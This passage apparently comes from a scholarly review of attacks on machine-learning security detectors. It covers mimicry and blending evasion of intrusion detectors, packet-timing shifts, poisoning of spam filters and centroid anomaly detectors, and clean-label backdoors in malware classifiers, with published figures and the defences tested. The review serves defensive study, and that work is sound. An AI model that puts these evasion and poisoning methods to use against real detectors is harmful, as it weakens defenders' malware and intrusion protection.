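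Košťál and Jureček did not test whether the altered programs still worked. They considered this beyond the scope of their study because all the generators are designed to preserve function, but they acknowledge that faulty files can still occur. By comparing files, they found that Pesidious sometimes produced the same output from several different inputs and in about 500 cases returned the original unchanged. They replaced these files, but this comparison would not reveal a program that crashes when it starts. Given what Scano and colleagues found on Android, the share of files that both evade EMBER and still do harm could be well below the published rates.

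Broken files matter less in the last part of the study, on poisoning, because a program that crashes can mislead a static classifier during training just as well as a working one.

Košťál and Jureček simulated a plausible accident in which a company collects new files, some of them altered malware, and labels them with an existing classifier. The altered files that fool this classifier enter the training data as harmless, so a successful evasion also poisons the training data. They trained 99 classifiers on each collection, varying the amount of altered malware and the share of it that was mislabeled.

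In the first collection, a classifier trained without any altered files missed 26.1% of altered malware. When mislabelled altered files made up 0.5% of the training data, it missed 92.8%. An F1 score combines how much malware a classifier catches with how often its alarms are right. The classifier's F1 score on ordinary files was 0.996 in both cases, so a company that tested only on those files would not have noticed the problem.

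With correct labels, the same files generally made the classifier better at catching altered malware. The improvement mostly remained when 10% of the labels were wrong, but not when 20% were.

The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% was probably so large partly because the first collection contains many similar files. A classifier trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the more varied second collection, so it had learned little that applied elsewhere. Mislabelled files also harmed the classifier trained on the second collection, although it tolerated a somewhat larger share of wrong labels. But this classifier had missed 72.9% of the altered malware even before the poisoning, so it had less room to get worse.

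## Evading network intrusion detection

A malware author can edit a file in private and test whether it still works before releasing it. Network traffic is harder to alter because an intrusion happens between two machines, and the attacker may control only one of them. The detector also monitors a continuous stream of activity, so its designers have to decide what to record, over what period, and what to compare it with.

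### What the detectors learn and what they see

Some intrusion detectors are classifiers trained on traffic labelled as harmless or as an attack. Others, called anomaly detectors, learn only from normal activity and flag whatever departs too far from it. They can therefore flag attacks that nobody has seen before, but they also flag harmless activity that is new.

*The Threat of Adversarial Attacks Against Machine Learning in Network Security* (Ibitoye, Abou-Khamis and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Laskov's group that compared learning with and without labels. Among the methods trained on labels, a decision tree did best on familiar kinds of attack, catching 95% with a false positive rate of 1%. These methods became much less accurate on attacks missing from the training data, while methods that group similar traffic without labels did about as well on new attacks as on familiar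 ones.

An attack has to differ from the attacks in the training data to evade a classifier, whereas it has to resemble normal activity to evade an anomaly detector. Evading an anomaly detector therefore requires the attacker to know what is normal on the target network.

Detectors also differ in the data they use. The first network detectors read the contents of packets, according to *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021). That takes a lot of computing power and fails when the traffic is encrypted, so many newer detectors use summaries of whole connections, such as their duration and the number of bytes exchanged. *NOS-Gate* (2026), a detector designed for home internet gateways, mainly uses the times and sizes of packets and never reads their contents. Host-based detectors run on the protected machine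 and may record a program's requests to the operating system, known as system calls.

### Hiding among normal system calls

In the 1990s, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues designed an anomaly detector modelled on the immune system. During training, it stores every sequence of six consecutive system calls that a program makes. Later, it monitors the program and counts the sequences that are not in this database. A mail program that suddenly opens a file, listens for network connections and starts a new process would produce several unfamiliar sequences.

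Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, asked whether an attacker who had already taken control of a program could do harm using only sequences of system calls that the detector treats as normal. They called this a mimicry attack. Suppose a simpler detector has stored the pairs of consecutive calls "open, read", "read, write" and "write, close". An attacker who opens a file and writes to it would produce the pair "open, write", which is not stored. Adding a read that does nothing makes the sequence "open, read, write", which contains only stored pairs.

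Such filler is easy to find, because almost any system call fails and does nothing if the program gives it an invalid argument. The detector recorded which calls a program made but ignored their arguments and whether they succeeded.

Wagner and Soto turned the search for a mimicry attack into a problem about two sets. If *A* is the set of call sequences that the detector accepts, and *M* is the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal, a mimicry attack exists exactly when

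*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅,

that is, when at least one sequence belongs to both. Since the detector needs to remember only the last five calls to judge the next one, a diagram with a finite number of states can represent *A*. A similar diagram represents *M*, including all the ways of adding filler. A standard algorithm can then find a sequence that belongs to both sets, or show that there is none, in polynomial time.

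They tried this on pH, a detector based on Forrest's design, which they had trained on two days of file downloads from an FTP server. Their first search found no way to disguise an existing attack on the server, because three of the calls it needed could not be reached through familiar runs. They then removed those calls and changed the attack to add a hidden administrator account instead of opening an interactive session. The new search produced a sequence of more than 130 calls, of which eight carried out the attack and the rest were filler.

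Wagner and Soto checked this sequence against the learned database but did not build it into a working attack. They tested only one exploit, one program and one detector, which they said established a risk but not its size. They assumed that the attacker can take over the program without making any unusual calls, and can predict most of the database from other machines with the same software. The failed first search suggests that the detector had some value, since it forced the attacker to change plans. They recommended that detectors record arguments and failed calls, which would make filler harder to hide.

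### Blending into normal bytes

PAYL, an anomaly detector from the mid-2000s, examined packet contents. For each packet length, it learned the average frequency of each byte value and how much that frequency varied. It scored a new packet by adding up the deviations from these averages, giving more weight to bytes whose frequency was normally stable.

This worked well against polymorphic attacks, which re-encode themselves so that every copy contains different bytes and no signature matches them all. None of the copies looks like normal traffic, because web requests consist mostly of printable characters, while attack code contains many non-printable bytes.

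In 2006, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues showed in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* how to make the copies look normal as well. The attacker first takes over a machine that already communicates with the target, observes its ordinary traffic, and profiles that traffic the same way the detector does. The attacker then replaces each byte value in the attack code with one that is common in normal traffic, pairing the most frequent values in each, and adds padding to correct the remaining differences. A small decoder travels with the attack and restores the original code at the target. The decoder itself must stay unencoded, so the attacker has to account for its bytes when choosing the replacements.

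The byte value that the encoded attack overuses most determines how much padding is needed. Suppose the encoded attack is 100 bytes long and 30 of them are the letter "e", which makes up only 20% of normal traffic. Thirty is 20% of 150, so the attacker has to add 50 bytes, none of them an "e". In general, a perfect match requires the length to grow by the factor

*δ* = max (frequency in the encoded attack / frequency in normal traffic),

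where the maximum is over all byte values.

The researchers collected 15 days of web traffic to their department at the Georgia Institute of Technology, trained PAYL on the first 14 days, and gave the attacker the last day's traffic. The attacker's profile of normal traffic stabilized after 8 to 40 packets. PAYL's threshold could be set to catch every attack disguised by CLET, the best public tool of the time, but the blended attacks scored well below that threshold.

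A stricter threshold did not help much. Even with a threshold strict enough to flag one normal packet in ten, PAYL missed an attack spread over five packets of 730 bytes. When the threshold flagged only one normal packet in 10,000, the attack could evade PAYL with a single packet of 1,460 bytes.

A second version of PAYL counted pairs of adjacent bytes, which are much harder to imitate. Finding a perfect one-for-one replacement for pairs is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, but an approximate match was usually good enough. Pairs also vary more in normal traffic, so the defender had to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and this removed most of the advantage of counting pairs.

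Fogla and colleagues suggested that the detector could instead count pairs of bytes separated by a randomly chosen gap, so that an attacker could know how the detector works and still not know which pairs to imitate. Their results were only preliminary. Fogla and Lee later treated blending attacks more formally in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*.

### Whether the early attacks count

Wagner and Soto published their work two years before Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game. Neither Wagner and Soto nor Fogla's group used the term "adversarial machine learning". Ibitoye and colleagues use that term only for attacks on learned models, which excludes attacks on detectors that follow hand-written rules. This limit is sensible because intrusion detectors have many weaknesses unrelated to learning.

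Ptacek and Newsham described one such weakness in 1998. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025) explains that two computers may reassemble the same ambiguous packets differently. A detector can therefore reconstruct a harmless message while the protected machine reconstructs a malicious one. Specialists have long called this "evasion", but it works just as well against a detector that uses only signatures, so it is not evasion of a learned model.

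Blending attacks on PAYL are clearly adversarial machine learning, because PAYL computes a profile from examples and compares a score with a threshold. The attack changes the features so that the score falls below the threshold. Biggio's group later used the same idea to attack PDF detectors.

Mimicry is a less clear case of adversarial machine learning. The model it defeated was about as simple as a learned model can be. It was a list of every call sequence the program made during training, with hardly any statistics. The filler works because the detector ignores call arguments, and a hand-written list of permitted sequences would have the same weakness. Mimicry still belongs to adversarial machine learning because the attacker searches for gaps in what the detector learned from data, and a different training period would have left different gaps. Wagner and Soto also expected their approach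 to work against detectors that used neural networks or other statistical models of sequences.

### What traffic allows

An attacker who breaks into a server controls only one side of the connection. The server determines how much it sends back and how quickly. Evasion is easier when malware contacts its own operator, because the attacker controls both ends and can choose what traffic passes between them.

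The messages also have to follow a protocol, the rules by which the two machines communicate. A server may reject a request that contains unexpected extra data, or close a connection that stays silent for too long. Similar problem-space constraints apply to malware files.

The features of a connection also depend on one another. Suppose a detector records the number of packets, the total number of bytes and the average packet size. A malicious connection has 10 packets and 6,000 bytes, so its average packet size is 600 bytes. The detector would accept the connection if the average were 900 bytes.

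| | Packets | Total bytes | Average size | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original connection** | 10 | 6,000 | 600 | Yes |
| **Only the average changed** | 10 | 6,000 | 900 | No |
| **300 bytes added to each packet** | 10 | 9,000 | 900 | Yes |
| **Contents rearranged into fewer packets, with some padding** | 7 | 6,300 | 900 | Yes |

No traffic could match the second row, because 10 packets averaging 900 bytes must total 9,000 bytes. Padding the connection to 9,000 bytes produces the average the attacker wants but raises the total by half, which the detector may flag. Using seven packets needs only 300 extra bytes but changes the packet count. Either change would also alter other features, such as the number of bytes per second. Either padded version could exist as traffic, but the attacker still has to make sure that the receiving program ignores the padding.

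### What a real attacker can know

Apruzzese and colleagues list five things an attacker may have power over: the training data, the features, the trained model, the detector's outputs, and the traffic itself as opposed to its feature values. They then ask how an attacker could gain each power, assuming the attacker already controls a machine inside the network.

Detectors and their training data are among the best-protected parts of a network, so an attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model. It is also hard for an attacker to get write access to the training data, which poisoning requires. But an experienced attacker can guess many of the features a detector uses, because most network detectors use similar ones.

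Finding out what a network detector flags is harder for an attacker than most experiments assume. The detector alerts an administrator, and the attacker sees nothing. If the detector also triggers automatic blocking, the attacker can learn something from which connections fail, but every test may raise an alarm. An attacker could also practise on a copy of the same commercial product, as Barreno and colleagues warned, but would have to find out which product the victim uses and how it is configured.

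An attacker can learn much more from a phishing filter inside a web browser. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2016 attack on the filter in Google Chrome, in which researchers could test as many pages as they liked on their own computer. They worked out which features were important and lowered one page's phishing score from 0.99 to 0.45.

The most realistic attacker in their analysis alters real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and cannot reach the training data. Few attacks published up to March 2021 fitted this description. One that did, by Aiken and Scott-Hayward in 2019, cut a detection rate from 99.9% to 70% by changing the contents of packets. An attack by Wu and colleagues evaded a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) in almost 80% of cases, but it needed feedback in the form of dozens of responses from the detector.

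These judgements rest on how organisations usually arrange their networks, and nobody measured how often attackers obtain each kind of access. The early attacks could still be realistic. Wagner and Soto and Fogla and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the detector, but mimicry and blending mainly require knowledge of normal activity. An attacker inside the network can observe some of that activity without querying the detector.

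### Recent experiments on traffic

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, October 2026) describes an attack that changes only when packets arrive. Many detectors divide time into windows and compute features for each one. Suppose a window lasts two seconds and an attacker's packets arrive after 0.1, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.9 seconds. Delaying the last packet by 0.2 seconds moves it into the next window. The first window now contains three packets instead of four, and the average gap between them rises from 0.6 to 0.75 seconds, though the attacker has sent the same data.

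The attack shifts packets across the nearest window boundary if the shift is no larger than the usual variation in the connection's timing. It sends no queries and needs no surrogate model. The attacker has to guess the window length, but common software uses only a few standard lengths. This attacker is close to the most realistic one that Apruzzese and colleagues describe.

Ennaji and colleagues used recordings from two test networks of industrial and household devices, ToN-IoT and DataSense. They shifted the packets' recorded times, reassigned the packets to windows, and recomputed all five features: the number of packets, the number of bytes, the time covered, and the average and spread of the gaps between packets. They attacked a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The table gives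 the share of previously detected windows that no longer raised an alarm when packets could move by up to one second.

| Dataset and attack | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DataSense, distributed denial of service** | 87% | 96% | 85% |
| **DataSense, reconnaissance** | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| **ToN-IoT, ransomware** | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| **ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

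The highest figures overstate the danger somewhat. When the attack moves every packet out of a window, the detector has nothing left to classify, and the published rates include that window as a successful evasion. The packets still arrive in a neighbouring window, where they may raise an alarm. One alarm can be enough to expose an intrusion, so the share of intrusions that escape notice could be much lower than the share of windows that do. The neural network was also less accurate than the other detectors on several kinds of attack before anyone altered the traffic.

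*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) reports more consistent success with NetMasquerade, which learns the patterns of harmless traffic and edits malicious packet sequences to match. Its average success rate was above 96% across 80 test scenarios involving six detectors, using at most ten editing steps. However, NetMasquerade learns from the detector's verdicts, which Apruzzese and colleagues consider hard to obtain on a real network.

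Watching a connection for longer can help the defender. *NetGuise* alters the first 30 packets of a connection to mislead a censor's traffic classifier. When the classifier used 100 packets instead of 30, one measure of evasion fell from 82.4% to 26.1% and another from 90.2% to 46.4%, with little change in accuracy on unaltered traffic. But *NetGuise* did not alter the later packets in this test, and an attacker who expected the classifier to use more packets could try to disguise those too. Waiting for 100 packets also gives the attacker more time before the detector reacts.

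Some detectors tolerate heavily disguised traffic. *Tracing the Chain* (2026) tests a detector of stepping stones, which are hijacked machines through which an attacker relays a connection to hide its origin. The detector looks for pairs of connections that carry the same activity. Its performance fell only modestly when dummy packets tripled the amount of traffic. These packets imitated the connection's own packet sizes but were not chosen to exploit the detector's errors. Random additions had also done little against spam filters and MalConv, but well-chosen additions evaded both. The result is therefore better evidence of robustness to ordinary noise than to a determined attacker.

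### Old datasets and edited tables

Researchers can rarely publish a company's traffic, so most experiments use a few public datasets. Many of the early attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed used KDD99, which they call outdated and widely deprecated. They say the same of Kyoto2006 and argue that neither dataset represents modern organisations' traffic or recent attacks. Whether an attack fools a detector trained on such data may therefore depend on patterns that no longer occur.

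Newer datasets solve only part of this problem. Ennaji and colleagues got success rates of 85% to 96% on distributed denial of service in the DataSense dataset and almost none in the other. Both datasets use the same label, but the DataSense attacks exhaust a server by keeping many slow connections open, while the term usually suggests a flood of traffic. A reader who saw only the DataSense results might have concluded that moving packets defeats detectors of denial-of-service attacks in general. Some results also rest on very few cases, such as about 16 usable connections for one type of attack.

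Many datasets include a table with one row of features per connection, so a researcher can lower a detector's score by changing a few numbers in a row, without producing a packet. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a real attacker could do this only by tampering with the software that converts traffic into features. An attacker with that much access to the detector would have easier ways to disable it.

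Experiments on tables can still be useful if the researchers check that the altered values fit together. Ennaji and colleagues measure how many altered windows have packet counts, durations and gaps that no real traffic could produce. Their features do not include average packet size, but a similar check that compared it with the packet and byte counts would reject the row with 10 packets, 6,000 bytes and an average of 900.

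Passing such a check does not show that the attack still works. Editing recorded traffic does not show this either, because the other machine's replies are fixed in the recording. A live server might respond to a delayed packet by requesting it again or closing the connection, which would change the features again.

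## Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning changes the detector itself, whereas evasion requires the attacker to disguise every new file or connection. If an attacker gets the right data into the training set, the detector may accept a series of later attacks, or raise so many false alarms that its owner switches it off. The attacker often doesn't need to break into any system to do this, because detectors learn largely from data that outsiders supply.

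### How an attacker's data reach a detector

A good malware classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes programs that firms write for themselves, many versions of popular products, and code built with different compilers. Security companies therefore collect samples from their customers' computers and from platforms such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file.

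Nobody can label so many files by hand, so companies often label each file using a rule based on how many antivirus products on such a platform flag it. In the EMBER dataset, every malicious file had been flagged by at least 40 products. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) labeled an Android app malicious if at least four products flagged it and harmless if none did, and discarded the rest.

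An attacker can't control these votes but can choose what to upload. The voting products will correctly label a harmless program with a few odd features "harmless", but they will also give that label to malware altered to evade them, as in the accident that Košťál and Jureček simulated.

Spam filters learn from users who mark messages as spam or as legitimate, and a spammer can open accounts and do the same. Many anomaly detectors keep learning from the unlabeled traffic they monitor. Anyone who can send a request to the protected server can add to the detector's training data but can't change or delete existing data.

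### Worm signatures and spam

Some of the earliest poisoning attacks targeted systems that wrote signatures automatically. One such system, Polygraph, looked for strings that copies of a worm (malware that spreads by itself) shared, even when the rest of each copy changed. As Severi and colleagues recount, Perdisci's group showed in 2006 that an attacker could keep such a system from producing a useful signature by mixing crafted noise into the traffic it learned from.

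Newsome's group described a related trick, the red herring. Suppose every early copy of a worm contains strings A, B and C, but the worm needs only A. The system learns a signature that requires all three, and the attacker then releases copies without B, which the signature misses. The attack works even though the early copies are correctly labeled as worms. A signature that required only some of the strings would resist this better but would also match more harmless traffic.

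*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes that also works with correct labels. The attacker sends spam containing a whole dictionary, and the user correctly reports it as spam. The attack needed only 1% of the training messages.

Suppose a naive Bayes filter has learned from 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "orchestra" appears in 20 of each, so its weight is zero. After the filter learns 100 dictionary messages as spam, the word appears in 120 of 5,100 spam messages, or 2.4%, which is nearly six times its 0.4% rate in legitimate ones. A word that appeared in 1,000 messages of each kind rises only from 20% of spam to 21.6%. The attack therefore mostly affects rarer words, such as names and technical terms, and an ordinary email may contain several of them.

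Nelson's group proposed a defence called "reject on negative impact" (RONI). It trains the filter with and without a new message, compares the results on messages the defender trusts, and discards the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse. RONI is well suited to stopping the dictionary attack, because each dictionary message pushes many legitimate emails towards the spam folder. It is much less suited to stopping an attack that targets one expected email, since the trusted messages probably include nothing like that email. Testing every message this way also takes a lot of computation.

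SpamBayes users noticed the work within weeks of the paper's publication, when Mason (2008) summarised the dictionary attack in *interesting paper*, a post to the filter's mailing list. Van Gasse (2008), replying under the same title to the suggestion that SpamBayes adopt RONI, described doing something similar by intuition when training a filter by hand.

### Choosing poison by calculation

The worm and spam attacks came from insight into how one learner worked. The general problem has two levels, because the attacker chooses the poison first and the defender then trains on it:

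choose *P* to maximise *E*(*θ*ₚ), where *θ*ₚ is the *θ* that minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *P*, *θ*).

*D* is the clean training data and *P* is the poison, which the attacker must choose from data they can submit. *L* is the training loss, which measures how badly a model with parameters *θ* fits its training data. The defender minimises *L* as usual and gets the parameters *θ*ₚ. *E* measures the errors the attacker wants, such as missed malware or false alarms on legitimate mail.

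Every change to the poison points *P* changes the trained model, so an attacker who tried out candidates would have to retrain for each one. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, found a shortcut for support-vector machines. The boundary of a support-vector machine depends on only some of its training points, so an attacker can calculate how it will shift if a poison point moves slightly.

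*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes a poisoning attack on these classifiers. The attacker copies a point from the class under attack, gives it the opposite label, and moves it slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error on a separate set of data. The attacker then updates the classifier and repeats the move until the error stops rising. This search can stop at a local maximum and miss the most damaging point.

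According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single poisoned training point raised the error rate in classifying handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. The attacker needed to know the algorithm and the training data, and to get a false label accepted. One point could hardly have as much effect among the millions of files used to train a commercial malware scanner.

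### Dragging a detector's centre

The two-level problem can be solved exactly for a simple anomaly detector. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studied a detector that averages the features of normal inputs to get a centre, accepts anything within a radius *r* of it, and flags the rest. PAYL, which detects unusual packet contents, works on a similar principle.

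Suppose the centre is the mean of 1,000 points, and the attacker wants to send an exploit that lies 3*r* from it. The detector will accept the exploit once the centre has moved 2*r* towards it. The detector rejects points outside the radius and doesn't learn from them, so the best poison point sits on the boundary, in the direction of the exploit. After the centre moves, the attacker places the next point on the new boundary.

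If the detector keeps all its data, the first poison point moves the mean by *r*/1,001, the second by *r*/1,002, and so on. After *i* points the total shift is approximately

*r* ln(1 + *i*/1,000).

Shifting the centre by 2*r* requires *i* = 1,000 × (e² − 1), or about 6,390 poison points. If the detector instead keeps only 1,000 points, and each new point replaces one at the current centre, every poison point moves the centre by *r*/1,000, so the attacker needs only 2,000.

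| Shift needed | Poison points if all data are kept | Poison points if each replaces one at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2*r* | about 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 4*r* | about 53,600 | 4,000 |

Keeping every old point reduces the influence of each new one, but it also prevents the detector from adapting to changes in normal traffic, which is the purpose of continuous learning. Kloft and Laskov found that discarding a random point is no safer, on average, than discarding one at the centre. When the detector instead discarded the old point nearest to the new one, a seemingly more cautious rule, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poison points, and it moved faster in data with more dimensions.

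These counts assume that only the attacker sends data. Legitimate requests pull the centre back, and the pull grows with the distance it has moved. Let *ν* be the attacker's share of the traffic and *D* the distance moved. With 1,000 points in memory, an average request pushes the centre forward by *νr*/1,000 and pulls it back by (1 − *ν*)*D*/1,000. The two balance at

*D* = *r* × *ν*/(1 − *ν*).

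An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by about 0.05*r* on average, however long the attack lasts. To move it by 2*r*, the attacker would have to send two thirds of the traffic.

Real exploits were much closer to the boundary than 2*r*. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds against a detector trained on recorded web requests, after adjusting the exploits so that only their malicious content set them apart. The exploits lay between 0.06*r* and 0.18*r* outside the boundary, so an attacker would have to supply 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation with an exploit predicted to need 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Reaching such a share takes many requests on a busy website, but may take only a few a minute on a quiet internal server.

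The balance also depends on the detector continuing to accept legitimate requests. Once the centre has moved, some legitimate requests fall outside the radius, so the detector stops learning from them and their pull on the centre weakens. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose that the defender monitor the false positive rate and stop the learning if the rate exceeds a limit, which was 0.5% in their experiment. With such a limit, the attacker can't gain much more than the formula allows.

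This guard requires a reliable estimate of the false positive rate, for example from a day's stored traffic. Kloft and Laskov also assume that normal traffic varies around a fixed centre. But on a real network, a new application could raise the false positive rate without any attack, and an attacker could presumably raise it on purpose to stop the detector from learning.

Another defence is to use robust statistics, which replace averages with measures that a few extreme values can't move far. If five requests have lengths of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 bytes, both the mean and the median (the middle value) are 100. A sixth request of 1,000 bytes raises the mean to 250 but the median only to 105. Severi and colleagues mention that Rubinstein's group used robust methods to protect detectors of unusual network traffic against small amounts of poison. However, an attacker who supplies half the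 data can move the median far too, and robust methods may discount rare but legitimate behaviour along with the poison.

### Backdoors with correct labels

People will eventually notice a poisoned detector that makes errors on ordinary files. A backdoor avoids this because the detector errs only on inputs that carry the trigger. In the two-level formula, *E* measures how much malware with the trigger gets past the detector, and the attacker must also keep errors on all other files nearly unchanged.

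Early backdoor research on images often assumed that the attacker trained the model, or could at least choose false labels. Security companies mostly train their own models, and the attacker does not control the antivirus votes that label the training files. A clean-label attack works under these conditions. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs and uploads them, and the voting products correctly label them harmless. A classifier trained on these files learns to associate the trigger with harmless software, and the attacker then adds the trigger to malware to evade detection.

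Severi and colleagues chose their triggers with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature value raises or lowers a model's score for a given file. One strategy picks influential features and gives them values that are rare or that favour neither class, so that a small number of poisoned files can determine which class the model associates with those values. The other picks the value most typical of harmless files, keeps only the files that have it, and repeats the process among those files to choose each further value. The resulting combination already occurs in real harmless software, so the poisoned files resemble ordinary ones.

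Their main test used EMBER's 600,000 training files, described by 2,351 features. In the most favourable case for the attacker, who could set any feature, 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set) and an eight-feature trigger made a classifier built from decision trees catch less than 3% of the triggered malware it had caught before. With 0.25% poison, it still missed more than half. Its false positive rate and its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. A neural network resisted better, and the size of the trigger affected it more than the amount of poison. With 1% poison, it caught about 5% of triggered malware when the trigger had 32 features and less than 1% when it had 128.

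Most of EMBER's features are very hard to set deliberately because they come from hashing, and many of the others depend on one another. Severi and colleagues wrote a tool that could set 17 features in working Windows programs. When they also designed the attack on a surrogate model instead of the target, the backdoored classifiers still caught about 55% of triggered malware. The weakest attacker they tested used a surrogate, a fifth of the training data and a blended trigger. That attack lowered detection of triggered malware by about 11 percentage points with 1% poison and by 40 points with 4%.

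Severi and colleagues also ran altered programs in a sandbox. All the harmless programs that had received the trigger kept their label, but only 61% to 66% of the malware still worked. The failures matter because malware that uses the backdoor has to run, unlike the poison. They estimated that their tool could prepare at most 47% of malware for use, counting the files to which it couldn't add the trigger. An attacker who writes new malware to fit the trigger would do better.

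The method also worked on other file types. With 1.5% poison, a PDF classifier caught only 21% of triggered malware. With 2% poison, an Android classifier caught 43%, even though the attack was limited to adding permissions and hardware requests to the apps' manifests.

Severi and colleagues then tried to filter out the poisoned files before training. To help the defender, they assumed the attacker would use the most influential features, and applied each filter to the 32 most important. The table shows the results for the decision-tree classifier, with 6,000 poisoned files and the 17 features the tool can set.

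| Filter | Conspicuous trigger: poison removed | Triggered malware caught | Blended trigger: poison removed | Triggered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56% | 0 | 83% |
| Clustering, which looks for tight groups of similar files | 3,372 | 71% | 1,607 | 84% |
| Spectral signatures, which look for the direction in which a subgroup differs | 961 | 67% | 328 | 79% |
| Isolation forest, which looks for files that stand out | 6,000 | 99% | 204 | 84% |

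The isolation forest removed every file with the conspicuous trigger, but also about 11,500 clean harmless files out of 300,000. The other filters removed far more clean files, up to 115,000, and still left much of the poison. None of the filters dealt with the blended trigger. But in this realistic setting, even without a filter, the classifier caught 83% of the malware carrying that trigger, so hiding the poison made the backdoor much less effective. The isolation forest's performance also depended heavily on the choice of features. On EMBER's full feature set, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files.

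### A backdoor for one family

Severi and colleagues' backdoor would protect any malware that carries the trigger. Yang and colleagues reasoned that malware authors have little incentive to protect one another, and that a backdoor for a single malware family might leave less trace in the model.

The attacker wants a small trigger that makes the target malware family pass as harmless. Other malware with the same trigger should still look malicious, and harmless apps should still look harmless. To find such a trigger, Yang and colleagues adjust it while holding a local model fixed, then retrain the model on apps that carry the new trigger, and repeat this up to 200 times. The attacker then discards the local model and submits only harmless apps with the finished trigger. The trigger works because it combines with features that apps in the target family already share, which is why they call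 the attack Jigsaw Puzzle.

The experiment used about 150,000 Android apps from 2015 and 2016. Poisoned apps made up 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 apps. Across ten target malware families, the backdoor let through between 74% and 98% of the malware that the clean classifier had caught. The same trigger also protected between 9% and 66% of other malware, depending on the target family. The backdoor was least selective for families that closely resembled other malware.

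In these tests the attacker knew the classifier's design and all its training data. In separate tests on three malware families, the attack mostly still worked when the attacker knew less. When the attacker had only a tenth of the training data, success rates ranged from 49% to 95%. When the defender already had two thirds of the target family's samples, correctly labelled, at least 88% still got past the classifier.

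To build real apps, Yang and colleagues extended the transplanting software of Pierazzi's group. They found suitable code for 2,171 of the classifier's 10,000 features and allowed for side effects when choosing which pieces of code to use. With these apps, the success rates for the three families were 79%, 92% and 93%. These figures don't show whether the malware still worked, which Scano's group later found to be the original software's weak point.

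Yang and colleagues tested four defences, of which MNTD was the strongest. MNTD trains thousands of small models, half of them with random backdoors, and then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by how they respond to chosen inputs. Yang and colleagues scored it by the probability that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. MNTD scored 0.92 against the blended backdoor of Severi and colleagues and 0.96 against a simple backdoor for all malware. It scored at most 0.56 against Jigsaw Puzzle and did no better on the triggers built from real code.

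A defender could look for a separate backdoor in each malware family, but the attacker could respond by dividing a family into smaller groups. Yang and colleagues suggest removing features specific to a single family, so that malware looks more alike to the classifier and a selective trigger is harder to find. They did not test this, and it could make the classifier less accurate.

### When a second model looks for change

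Malware changes over time, so a classifier gradually becomes outdated. Some defenders therefore use a drift detector, a second model that flags files unlike those in the training data. Analysts inspect the most unusual ones and add them to the classifier's training data. An attacker has to fool both models, so the poisoned files should look unusual enough for the drift detector to select them, while the later malware should look ordinary.

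In the August 2026 study *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, researchers in Toronto attacked a malware classifier and a drift detector together. The attacker knew a tenth of the original training data and added a trigger to harmless files, which kept their correct labels. An attack succeeded if the classifier accepted the malware and the drift detector did not rank it among the 500 most unusual files, which analysts would inspect. Those 500 were chosen from the month's new files, which numbered about 6,200 for Windows and 4,100 for Android.

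Against the classifier alone, 87% to 100% of triggered malware passed with 100 poisoned Windows files, depending on the surrogate. However, the same changes to the malware achieved 96% to 100% without any poisoning, so these results don't show that the backdoor was needed. Poisoning made a clearer difference when the attacker could add only 50 features to an Android app. In that case, adding 4,000 poisoned apps, or nearly 5% of the training set, raised the success rate from about 72% to 87%.

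Against both models, more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. The drift detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and tries to reconstruct the features from it. One of the detectors, CADE, then measures each file's distance from the centre of the harmless files and from the centre of the malicious ones. Every poison point in Kloft and Laskov's detector moves the centre towards the attacker's goal, but poison in CADE also changes the space in which the distances are measured. The Toronto researchers explain that the autoencoder has to keep the poisoned files distinguishable in order to reconstruct them. If there isn't enough room near the harmless centre, it moves files with the trigger further away, where they look unusual.

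The measurements support this explanation only in part. In a small autoencoder, the average distance of triggered Windows malware from the centre of the harmless files rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. With a trigger from a different surrogate, the distance barely changed, and in a larger autoencoder it did not rise steadily. The effect may therefore depend on the autoencoder's limited capacity, and an attacker could avoid it by submitting fewer poisoned files.

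The study worked with feature values and did not build the altered programs. For Android, it assumed that an attacker could add any of almost 17,000 features. It also assumed that every file added in retraining came from the attacker, whereas a real company would add many clean files too.

### Tracing the source and repairing the model

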